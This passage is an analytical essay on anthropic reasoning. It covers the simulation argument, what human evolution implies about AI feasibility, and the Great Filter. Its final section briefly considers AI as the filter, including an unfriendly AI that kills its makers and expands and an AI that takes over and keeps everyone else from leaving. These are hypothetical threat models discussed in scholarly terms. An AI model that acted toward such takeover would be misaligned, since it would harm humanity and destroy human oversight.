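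In Thomas's example, if you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody like you is ever simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated must then be at least 10 to 1:

1. Being real in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being real in a world with them.
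2. In the world with simulations, being simulated is 100 times as likely as being real.
3. The three possibilities therefore have weights of 9, 1 and 100, which puts being simulated ahead of being real by 100 to 10.

A small chance of an enormous number of simulations can make the expected ratio very large. Carlsmith imagines a world in which simulations look prohibitively expensive, the government has permanently banned them, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Forecasters who assume they are real still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion ancestor simulations. The expected ratio is a billion, so by Thomas's reasoning the people in this world should be almost certain that they are simulated.

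Carlsmith accepts the proof but rejects the forecast as a guide to what we should believe if we are real. The forecasters were not thinking about simulation arguments when they made it. We can instead keep the 90% and 10% as our overall credences in the two kinds of world, and split the 10% between being real and being simulated.

| | Real, no simulations | Real, many simulations | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
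| Thomas: the forecast holds if you are real | 8.2% | 0.9% | 90.9% |
| Carlsmith's alternative: the forecast holds overall | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Both rows satisfy Thomas's inequality. In the bottom row, if you assume you are real, the chance of a world with many simulations is only about 0.1%, so the expected ratio and the odds that you are simulated are both 0.11.

The rows are also exactly what SIA and SSA give for these priors when the reference class is people with experiences like ours. Thomas does not appeal to SIA, but his premise that ordinary forecasts are right *if we are real* has the same effect. Carlsmith's alternative requires SSA's odd inference from our being real to a future without simulations. It also fits badly with his preference for SIA, under which the top row is correct. Thomas has answered the self-undermining objection, but the high odds depend on choosing SIA over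 SSA, a choice people already disputed in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

A version of Birch's objection still applies to Thomas's argument. We seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while simulators would probably save effort by faking most of it. If Thomas limits the reference class to people who live in such a universe, few simulated people will qualify, and the expected ratio of simulated to real people drops. Leaving out this restriction means ignoring evidence that we are real.

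Thomas's preferred responses, offered tentatively, are that our evidence is only that the universe *appears* vast, or that in a situation like this we can't know that it is vast. These should persuade people who think a real astronomer and a perfectly deceived one have the same evidence. Others hold that the real astronomer knows something the deceived one does not. If that knowledge rules out being simulated, no ratio is large enough to outweigh it.

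### Carlsmith's version without empirical premises

Carlsmith drops the claims about computing power. His version uses only the constraint that you can't give more than a trivial credence to being a real person in a world where almost everyone with experiences like yours is simulated. If there were 999,999 simulated people for each real one, at most a millionth of your credence in that scenario could go to being real. Someone who thinks the scenario has a 20% chance can therefore give at most a one-in-five-million chance to being one of its real people.

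To show why, Carlsmith describes a scientist who builds a room with a red button. A sign says that if you are real, pressing the button will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like yours, facing the same button and sign. If you are simulated, nothing will happen. You walk in, intending to press it. Carlsmith says he would be uncomfortable feeling sure that he was real, even if a ten-sided die gave only a 10% chance that the button would be pressed.

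If the scanner were imperfect, the simulated people would see slightly different random specks of light, but it would be strange if this made you confident that you were real. Much the same reasoning applies to ancestor simulations whose inhabitants have different books on their shelves. These details distinguish you from everyone else, but a real person is no more likely to have them than a simulated person is.

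This is a better answer to Birch than Bostrom's. A government whose announcements have always been reliable might announce that the stars are real and that it will later run a billion simulations of this period, in which the stars will be fake. The simulated citizens would hear the same broadcast. You don't have to trust the claim about the simulations more than the claim about the stars, because the constraint applies to the two claims together. You can still believe that there will be no simulations.

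The answer still depends on real and simulated citizens having the same evidence, or nearly the same. Carlsmith admits that a theory of evidence that denies this could block the argument. But someone in the room with the button who relied on such a theory would have to be confident of being real while expecting a billion people to reason the same way and be wrong. That seems worse than giving up some confidence about the stars.

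Evidence that you are real can also be strong without being decisive. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that generate simulated experience would produce something much poorer and more chaotic than ours, and that we cannot assume the simulators want anything better. This is a reason to expect fewer simulated people with experiences like ours. But if there are many of them, the coherence of your experience does not help you tell whether you are simulated, since theirs is coherent too. Even if the details of your life favour being real by a million to one, a billion simulated people per real person would still leave odds of 1,000 to 1 that you are simulated.

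Without the computing premises, the argument concludes only that either simulated people are not the majority of people with experiences like ours, or we are simulated. The first could be true because civilizations die out or choose not to run simulations, but also because simulations require too many resources or because simulated people can't be conscious. This makes the disjunction less interesting than Bostrom's, but the argument no longer relies on an estimate of computing power that its conclusion could undermine.

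### What progress in AI changes

Bostrom says superintelligent AI would reduce the computation that simulations need, because it could invent details when someone looked for them and repair inconsistencies. He also says that if our civilization approached technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, extinction would become less likely and the other two alternatives more likely. Suppose you start with a credence of 1/3 in each alternative, and such a safe approach is one-fifth as probable if extinction is the usual fate as it is under either other alternative. After observing a safe approach, your credences would be 1/11 for extinction and 5/11 for each of the others. Evidence that advanced AI destroys nearly every civilization that builds it would instead make extinction more likely and the other two less likely.

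Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both said that running simulations ourselves should make us confident that we are simulated. Thomas argues that it need not, because most simulated worlds would probably not contain simulations of their own. If the real world runs 100 simulations, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there, 99% of all the worlds contain no simulations. Finding simulations in your own world is then evidence that it is the real world or close to it.

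Suppose this arrangement and a reality in which simulations are impossible are equally likely, and every world has the same population. The table shows your credence that you are simulated. For SSA, the reference class is everyone in all these worlds.

| | Before | After you find that your world runs simulations |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 99.98% | 99% |

Discovering that your world runs simulations shows that they are possible, which matters a great deal under SSA. Under SIA you were already almost sure of that, so the discovery mainly rules out that you are in one of the 10,000 simulated worlds that run none. If there were only one layer of simulations, the discovery would show that you were real under either principle. Bostrom expects most simulated civilizations never to run genuine simulations, because the people simulating them could stop them from using too much computing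 power.

Thomas adds that we might observe only computers that *appear* to be running simulations. If simulated and real people are equally likely to see this, it isn't evidence either way. So Thomas is right that running simulations need not raise the odds that we are simulated, although it does in the top row.

Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that advanced civilizations would decline to run simulations. A civilization can't be sure it is real, and if it is simulated, its own simulations use computing power at every level below it. If the people it creates also run simulations, total demand will eventually exceed what the bottom level can supply, or someone lower down will shut off a branch to protect themselves. Harris concludes that civilizations would very probably refrain from running simulations, to preserve themselves. Unlike controlling nuclear weapons, this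 doesn't require cooperation, since each civilization has its own reason to hold back.

On a website called *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom replies that almost all mature civilizations would have to abstain from running simulations. If 10% of civilizations mature and each one that runs simulations runs a million, the simulated fraction falls below 1% only if fewer than about one mature civilization in ten million runs any. A few civilizations that valued simulations more than their own safety, or a few disobedient members of cautious ones, would be enough to exceed that rate.

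The motive for not running simulations is also unstable, as Harris acknowledges in discussing Greene's work. The less inclined civilizations are to run simulations, the less likely any of them is to be in one, and the less it has to fear from running its own. Harris gives a good reason to think civilizations are more likely to abstain, but not to treat this as nearly certain.

### The disjunction and the simulation hypothesis

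In the example with even odds and 1,000 simulated people per real one, the credence that you are simulated ranges from 0.1% to 99.8%, depending on the principle and the class. The credence that you are a *real person in the world full of simulations* barely changes, at 0.05% under SSA with the narrow class, 0.1% under SIA, and no more than 0.1% under SSA with the wide class. The disjunction therefore holds in every case in that table, at least in Carlsmith's form. Bostrom's form also holds for anyone who accepts his claims about consciousness and computing power.

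Adlam would reject the step that all these calculations share, dividing credence equally among the people in one world. Without that step, you could give the whole 50% to being real. But Adlam's objection covers only pure self-location, and ancestor simulations would probably not reproduce anyone's experiences exactly. An outsider could then wonder whether the person with your experiences is simulated, so by Adlam's test the uncertainty is only superficially self-locating. The objection is strongest for perfect copies, but there the alternative to dividing credence equally is the confidence that looked uncomfortable in the room with the button.

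The simulation hypothesis itself is harder to defend. Making it nearly certain requires either SIA or Thomas's premise about what to believe if we are real, and also a population that is finite or has a suitable limiting density. Under SSA with the narrow class, the hypothesis is about as probable as the claim that most people like us are simulated, and nobody has strong evidence either way on that claim.

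## Testing the argument from human evolution to the feasibility of AI

Some writers treat our existence as evidence that engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that since evolution produced several intelligent species, we should be confident of doing the same before long, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. Chalmers argued more formally in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

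Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is that if a blind process produced intelligence, designers with foresight should not find it extremely hard to do the same. The second is that designers could produce intelligence by simulating evolution on a fast enough computer. Both assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

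### The selection effect

To test that assumption, Shulman and Bostrom compare an easy case, in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and a hard case, in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

The same problem doesn't arise for most other traits. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar as a contrast. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, because a civilization can arise on a planet without it. If sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, finding it here favours the higher figure by a factor of 100.

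What we can infer from our own intelligence depends on which principle of self-locating probability and which reference class we use. The table assumes that the universe is large enough to contain civilizations even if intelligence rarely evolves, and that every planet with life has conscious animals.

| How we treat our existence | Bayes factor for the easy case |
|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | About 10^1000 |
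| SSA, class of evolved intelligent beings | 1 |
| SSA, class of all conscious animals | About 10^1000 |
| SIA | About 10^1000 |

If the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so its having evolved here is no evidence about how hard that is. If the class also includes other animals, our intelligence is surprising on the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, because almost every conscious creature would then live on a planet without a civilization. But someone who rejected wide reference classes because of the Adam and Eve thought experiments can't consistently use one here.

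The size of the universe also matters because, as Brewer and colleagues find, our existence counts only against theories on which observers would probably not arise anywhere. If there were 10^24 planets with life, the hard case would give a chance of about 10^−976 that even one civilization existed, so it is a serious alternative only if the universe is vastly larger.

Under SIA, evidence favouring the hard case by 10^24 to 1 would still leave odds of about 10^976 to 1 for the easy case. (In an infinite universe, this comparison needs a measure.) But SIA counts only observers with our evidence, who live on an old planet and see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly and almost everywhere, fewer civilizations would appear as late as ours, and earlier ones might have colonized the Earth before we evolved. SIA therefore favours an intermediate difficulty of evolving intelligence.

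The simulation hypothesis loosens the limit further. If most people like us are simulated, their number depends on how much of the universe's computing material civilizations claim. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of it, additional civilizations add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but rules out anything like the hard case.

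### What other animals show

Someone who uses SSA with the class of evolved intelligent beings can still learn from the rest of the evolutionary record. Observation selection guarantees that our ancestors evolved the traits that intelligence requires, but not that other lineages evolved them independently.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. These cases are strong evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to fairly sophisticated cognition without extraordinary luck.

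Cases of convergent evolution are weaker evidence about the steps before and after them. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so the first one might have been arbitrarily improbable. The common ancestor might also have had some hidden advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use opsins, proteins that their common ancestor already had.

No other species has reached human-level intelligence. This is only weak evidence that the last steps to that level were hard to evolve, because the first technological species may occupy the niche and drive its rivals to extinction. Crow or octopus brains may also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as chess programs outplay people but can't do anything else.

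### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 Carter compared the time evolution would typically need to produce observers, if planets stayed habitable indefinitely, with the time a planet actually stays habitable. The first depends on biology and the second on the life of a star. These seem unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. If evolution typically needed much less time than planets stay habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically needs much more. If so, most planets never produce observers, and those that do usually produce them late in their habitable period.

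On this model, evolution had to pass through several hard steps. A step is hard if it would happen eventually but probably not in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Surprisingly, hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are far harder than others:

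1. Once the previous step has happened, a hard step has the same tiny chance, λ × dt, of happening in any short interval dt. Each step has its own rate, λ.
2. The chance that n steps happen at a particular set of times, in the right order, is therefore almost exactly the product of their n rates and n intervals, whatever the times are.
3. Now consider only planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period, T. The rates multiply every possible history by the same number, so they cancel, and every ordered set of times is equally likely.
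4. This is like dropping n points at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of T/(n + 1).

Step r therefore happens, on average, at time rT/(n + 1). Carter takes T to be about 6 billion years, of which about 5 billion have passed. With five hard steps, the average gap is 1 billion years and the last step comes, on average, at 5 billion years. Carter finds that five steps fit the fossil record best, or six if life began on Mars. Individual gaps can still differ greatly from the average.

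Hanson illustrates the result with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will seem to take about as long as one that normally takes ten. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

The timing of human evolution can limit the number of hard steps, but not how hard they were. The chance of finishing n hard steps by time t, given that they finish by T, is (t/T)^n. If 80% of Earth's habitable period has passed, seven hard steps would finish this early on 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that complete them while habitable, and fifty would do so on only one in 70,000.

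Hard steps are also unlikely to cluster in our recent past. If there were seven and the last has just happened, the other six should be scattered at random over about 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. This matters for AI because engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent the cell, so a hard step in brain design would worry them more than one in the origin of life.

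Shulman and Bostrom find that the selection-effect objection is "wholly or moderately defused", depending on how we reason about observers. SIA defuses it wholly, while under SSA the evidence from animals and timing still defuses it moderately. Their conclusion seems right for scenarios with many hard steps, but a single step with a chance of 1 in 10^1000, taken when the first nervous system evolved, would leave the same record.

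### Does the fossil record show that intelligence is rare?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reverse Carter's method by fixing the number of transitions and estimating how long each would typically take. Their prior for these times gives equal weight to every order of magnitude from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years. The table shows their credence that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving during Earth's habitable period.

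| Transitions in the model | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The dates are strong evidence against very fast transitions, since intelligence would then have appeared much earlier. But they can't be used to distinguish slow transitions from almost impossible ones, so how pessimistic the answer is depends largely on the upper limit of the prior. In the three-transition model, lowering that limit to 40 billion years would leave a 10% credence that intelligence had more than a 1 in 10 chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable. They also acknowledge that SIA would reverse their result.

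Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he saw no reason for our arrival to be delayed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; journal version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that Earth's environment caused the delay. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. In their alternative model, there are no hard steps, and each transition followed once the environment allowed it.

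They also doubt that a transition must be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. The first lineage to make the transition may have prevented others from making it, or other lineages may have made it and then died out. The ancestor of plants and algae acquired its photosynthetic organs from a captured bacterium over a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had never happened again. Then biologists recognized a similar capture, from about 100 million years ago, in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

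Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. A late rise in oxygen explains why intelligence did not appear sooner, but not how likely it was to appear afterwards. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for oxygen, they still put over 60% of their credence on chances below one in 10^12, using the same wide prior. The alternative also requires that the rise in oxygen was likely. It removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps without showing that intelligence is common.

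Watson's *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding periods in which the next step can't yet happen. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson suggests the hard steps were the origins of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of cells with nuclei, and of humans. If he is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be very rare on other planets. Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on planets like Earth, and telescopes may be able to settle the disagreement.

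### Life's early start

Life seems to have appeared within about half a billion years of Earth's formation, which many people take as a sign that it starts easily. Brewer and colleagues test this with FIC. Let λ be the average number of times life would start per billion years on a habitable planet, N the number of such planets, T the time each stays habitable and t the time life took to start here. The probability of our evidence is then proportional to

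(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

The first factor is the probability that life starts at least once in the universe, which is close to 1 unless the expected number of cases is less than about one. The rest measures how well λ explains our dates.

With t at 0.5 billion years and T at 10 billion, the best-fitting rate is two starts per billion years. That rate makes our evidence only about seven times as probable as a rate of one start per *trillion* years would, provided there are enough planets. If T is 5.5 billion years, the ratio is about four. Lowering the rate further barely changes either ratio until the first factor begins to fall.

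An early start is therefore some evidence that life is common, but it is weak. Brewer and colleagues explain that a much stronger conclusion, published in 2002, came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates. Even if life starts easily, a later step could make intelligence rare.

### The cost of repeating evolution

If intelligence was not hard to evolve, could we produce it by repeating evolution on a computer? Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost from the number of neurons a simulation would have to include:

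1. There are about 10^19 insects. Giving each of them 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, makes 10^24 neurons.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model, and over a million with a realistic electrical one. More detailed models could need 10^10, while models that treat groups of neurons together could need as little as one per neuron.
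4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the speed required by 10^9.

They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although these inputs produce about 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and the power of ordinary computers was growing tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching even 10^31, an increase of 15 orders of magnitude, would have taken a century.

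Engineers could use far less computation than a full simulation of evolution would need by selecting directly for intelligence, since natural selection also favors traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to show that repeating evolution is practical.

Computing capacity at the largest sites has since grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown tenfold in just under two years. Even at that pace, which depends on building ever larger sites, an increase of 15 orders of magnitude would take 29 years.

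### What building AI has settled

AI developers trained neural networks, largely on text that people had written, without waiting for enough computing power to repeat evolution. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most tests of AI ability become too easy within years or even months. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's combined index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI systems can automate increasingly large and difficult tasks, and make engineers at leading labs about 1.6 times as fast.

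Shulman and Bostrom define human-level AI as matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, which is a demanding standard. But in 2012 they were asking whether the problem might be so hard that only astronomical luck could solve it. Engineers have since built systems that do a wide range of intellectual work on affordable hardware, so we no longer need to infer the answer from human evolution.

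The choice of principle now matters little to that question, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the easy and hard cases start at even odds, and the probability that human-level AI is feasible is 90% in the easy case and 30% in the hard case. Suppose also that the progress we have seen is 1,000 times as probable if human-level AI is feasible as if it is not. The reference class for SSA is evolved intelligent beings.

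| | AI is feasible: before progress | AI is feasible: after progress | Intelligence evolves easily: before | Intelligence evolves easily: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 60% | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| SIA | 90% | 99.99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

SIA's factor of 10^1000 cannot raise the credence that AI is feasible above 90%, because it applies to evolution and the link from evolution to engineering is uncertain. The factor of 1,000 applies directly to AI, and it almost eliminates the disagreement about feasibility.

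The disagreement about evolution remains, and the 75% may be too high. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers symbolic language as a possible bottleneck in the evolution of intelligence. If language was the lucky step, developers who train models on human writing start with its results. Their success might then be as likely in the hard case as in the easy one, and if so, someone using SSA should stay at 50%.

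## Testing arguments from the absence of aliens and from our own survival

If intelligence evolves easily, it is hard to explain why the sky looks empty. Hanson (1998) points out in *The Great Filter* that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. He expects some of our descendants to do the same in space once they can, even if most prefer to stay home. Within a million years they could be spreading at close to the speed of light and rebuilding the star systems they settle. These changes would be visible from far away, but astronomers have seen nothing like them.

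Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star system to visible colonization, including self-reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals with big brains. We are at the eighth. At least one step must be far less likely than it looks, because apparently nobody in the visible universe has completed all nine. Hanson calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter. The easier the earlier steps were, the less likely we are to complete the last one, so he regards evidence of alien life as bad news.

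Our failure to see aliens is less surprising once we account for how little we know. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu reports a 2018 finding by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that current scientific uncertainty leaves a high chance that we are alone. Their range of estimates for how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude.

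This limits what we can infer from an empty sky. Suppose there is a 30% chance that life is so rare that we are alone. The probability of an empty sky is then at least 30%, even if every civilization at our stage goes on to expand. The Bayes factor for a late filter that makes an empty sky certain is therefore at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which can raise a 10% credence in such a filter to no more than 27%.

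### Grace's argument

Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that SIA makes a late filter much more likely. Hanson accepts the argument in *Very Bad News* and describes Grace's diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. One planet reaches our stage in each of the two worlds where the filter comes before life or before intelligence, and all three do in the world where it comes just before space colonization. SIA gives this last world a credence of 3/5 because it contains three of the five planets at our stage.

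The effect is much stronger with realistic numbers of planets. Suppose there are 10^10 planets and two equally likely hypotheses. If the filter is early, 10 civilizations reach our stage and 9 of them expand. If it is late, 10^9 reach our stage and 10 expand. An empty sky is about equally likely either way, because nearly the same number of civilizations expand. But the late filter produces 10^8 times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA favours it by 10^8 to 1. Your credence that our civilization will expand falls from 45% to about one in 50 million.

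The table also shows SSA with two reference classes. An expanded civilization is assumed to have 10^15 times as many people as one at our stage. In the last row, each expanded civilization also simulates people at our stage, 10^15 times as many as live in one real civilization.

| | Bayes factor for the late filter |
|---|---|
| SSA, people at our stage | 1 |
| SSA, everyone including members of expanded civilizations | 90 million |
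| SIA | 100 million |
| SIA, with simulations | 1.1 |

Under SSA with the narrow class, finding ourselves at our stage favours neither hypothesis, because both contain people at that stage. With the wide class, the fact that we don't belong to an expanded civilization favours the hypothesis that 10^9 civilizations never expanded, because it is less surprising under that hypothesis. How strongly it does so depends on how populous expanded civilizations are. If they were no more populous than civilizations at our stage, the factor would be only 1.9. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) likewise finds that SSA's result varies with the parameters, while the other two principles it examines reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction.

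SIA leads to doom here, although it cancelled the doomsday argument, because the extra people in the larger world are at our own stage and could be us. In the doomsday argument, they were born after us, so we knew we were not among them. Grace makes this point in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, and it explains why SIA slightly strengthens the wide-class result instead of cancelling it. Hanson had embraced SIA partly because it blocked the doomsday argument. After reading Grace, he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became much keener on building refuges.

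The argument is easier to judge if we imagine finding traces of a civilization at our stage on a randomly chosen planet. The chance of this is one in a billion if the filter is early and one in ten if it is late, so the discovery would favour a late filter by 10^8 to 1 under any of the principles. Using SIA amounts to treating the Earth as that randomly chosen planet, but using SSA with the narrow class does not, because nobody could have found themselves on a planet where no civilization arose.

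*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out what we know about when we exist in cosmic history. If all 10^9 civilizations had reached our stage within the last thousand years, none would have had time to spread far, and the empty sky would be little evidence about their prospects. But many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if civilizations were common now but almost absent until recently.

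The last row of the table is a more serious problem for Grace's argument. Xu argues that anyone who follows SIA this far should also count simulated people. Under both hypotheses, there are about ten expanding civilizations, and the people they simulate vastly outnumber everyone on the unexpanded planets, so the late filter's advantage almost disappears. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such simulations would be enough, because it would contribute about 10,000 times as many expected people like us as the late filter does without them. Xu concludes that SIA implies we are simulated, and that it gives no strong reason to expect a late filter in unsimulated reality.

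This is a good reply to someone who accepts SIA, but it isn't very comforting. If we are simulated, our future depends on what the simulators do, and the prospects of real civilizations may have little bearing on ours.

### Models of expanding civilizations

The example with 10^10 planets fixes the number of expanding civilizations in advance. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, treats it as unknown and asks how many we should expect to see. Suppose expanding civilizations appear at random at a rate α and spread at a fraction v of the speed of light. The calculation then has four steps:

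1. The chance that nobody has yet reached our part of space is e^(−αv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe.
2. The expected number of civilizations we could see is α(1 − v³)s. These are the ones whose light has reached us but whose spacecraft have not.
3. Olson starts with equal credence in each order of magnitude of α. SIA favours high rates because they come with more civilizations like ours, but very high rates would have left no empty space for us to evolve in. Together these make the average value of αs equal to 1/v³.
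4. The expected number of visible civilizations is therefore 1/v³ − 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − v³.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Expected number visible | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 27% |

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), seeing no aliens is unsurprising if alien civilizations expand fast, but very surprising if they expand slowly. Olson finds it suspicious that these results barely depend on astronomy, and considers SIA the weakest part of the argument.

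In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) use the same model to estimate q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. If you begin with equal credence in every value from 1% to 100%, your median estimate falls from about 50% to 10%. Grace's argument has nearly the same form. In the example with 10^10 planets, q is 90% if the filter is early and one in 10^8 if it is late, a ratio of 90 million. The shift in that example is enormous because such a tiny value of q was given a non-negligible prior probability.

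A low q could have a harmless cause, such as civilizations choosing not to expand. But Olson and Ord show that the correction applies separately to every independent hurdle that all civilizations face. If a civilization has to survive and then decide to expand, SIA makes us more pessimistic about both. A survey that found no expanding civilizations would not reverse this pessimism. Only our own successful expansion would reverse it, and by then it would be too late for the information to help us.

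The model also makes a prediction that we can test sooner. SIA divides the probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed, so someone who gave equal credence to 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light should favour the slower speed by 729 to 1. Olson and Ord therefore expect unforeseen difficulties for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to the stars at 0.2 times the speed of light. If much higher speeds prove practical, that would also count against their pessimism about survival.

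Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, ask why humanity seems to have appeared so early. On the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of having produced a civilization rises steeply with time, and many stars will outlast the Sun. Under most assumptions, more than 99% of civilizations would then appear after today. They suggest that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that evolves in empty space has to do so early.

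"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On its account, we don't see them because they expand so fast that their spacecraft arrive soon after their light. The estimates assume that our date is typical of the dates when expanding civilizations begin, whether or not we ever expand. This applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class we may not belong to, so the estimates depend on whether that class is the right one.

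Their model also quantifies Hanson's bad news. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations expand. For us to expect another to be active there now, that fraction would have to be below one in ten million.

### Could AI be the filter?

Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* that most civilizations destroy themselves with AI before they can settle other planets. He suggests they last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable by radio. On his optimistic assumptions, one such civilization appears in our galaxy every century, so only one or two exist at any time. It would then be unsurprising that radio searches have found nothing.

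But at that rate about 50 million civilizations would have appeared over the past five billion years. If even one in a million had left behind an AI that spread through space, our galaxy would have produced 50 such AIs. Garrett himself says that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to space travel.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) objects that an unfriendly AI that replaced its makers and went on acquiring resources would itself be the kind of expanding civilization that we don't see. Takeover by such an AI therefore can't explain the empty sky, whichever principle of self-location we use. But this isn't evidence that takeover is unlikely. In the early-filter example, all nine expanding civilizations could be AIs that killed their makers. In the late-filter example, though, the chance of *any* expansion is one in 10^8, so someone persuaded by Grace should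 expect neither a human future in space nor an AI that takes over and spreads.

Other AI catastrophes could leave nothing for distant observers to detect, but they would have to kill more than the species that built the AI. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that Earth will remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. If a disaster killed every human but left other complex life, intelligence could evolve again, so the disaster would probably only delay expansion into space.

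| Catastrophe | Would the sky stay silent? |
|---|---|
| An AI kills its makers and expands | Not if its expansion is visible |
| A war fought with AI weapons sterilizes the planet | Yes |
| A war fought with AI weapons kills everyone but leaves complex life | Perhaps only until intelligence evolves again |
| An AI kills its makers and then breaks down | The same |
| An AI takes over, stays at home and stops anyone else from leaving | Yes, for as long as it lasts |

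Garrett's example of an AI-triggered nuclear war probably belongs in the third row. The last row is a variant of Hanson's suggestion that a world government might permanently forbid expansion because it feared losing control of the colonists.

An AI might also have no desire to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a recent proposal by Popov that rational AIs would not expand into space, since people explore it largely for prestige. The paper replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send out probes. It suggests this expansion could be quiet enough for us to miss. A lack of desire to expand can serve as the filter only if almost every AI shares it. Quiet expansion is possible, but it would mean there may be no filter to explain.

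### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described how our survival biases the historical record, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". Nobody is left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone, so survivors see fewer disasters than really occur and may underestimate the danger.

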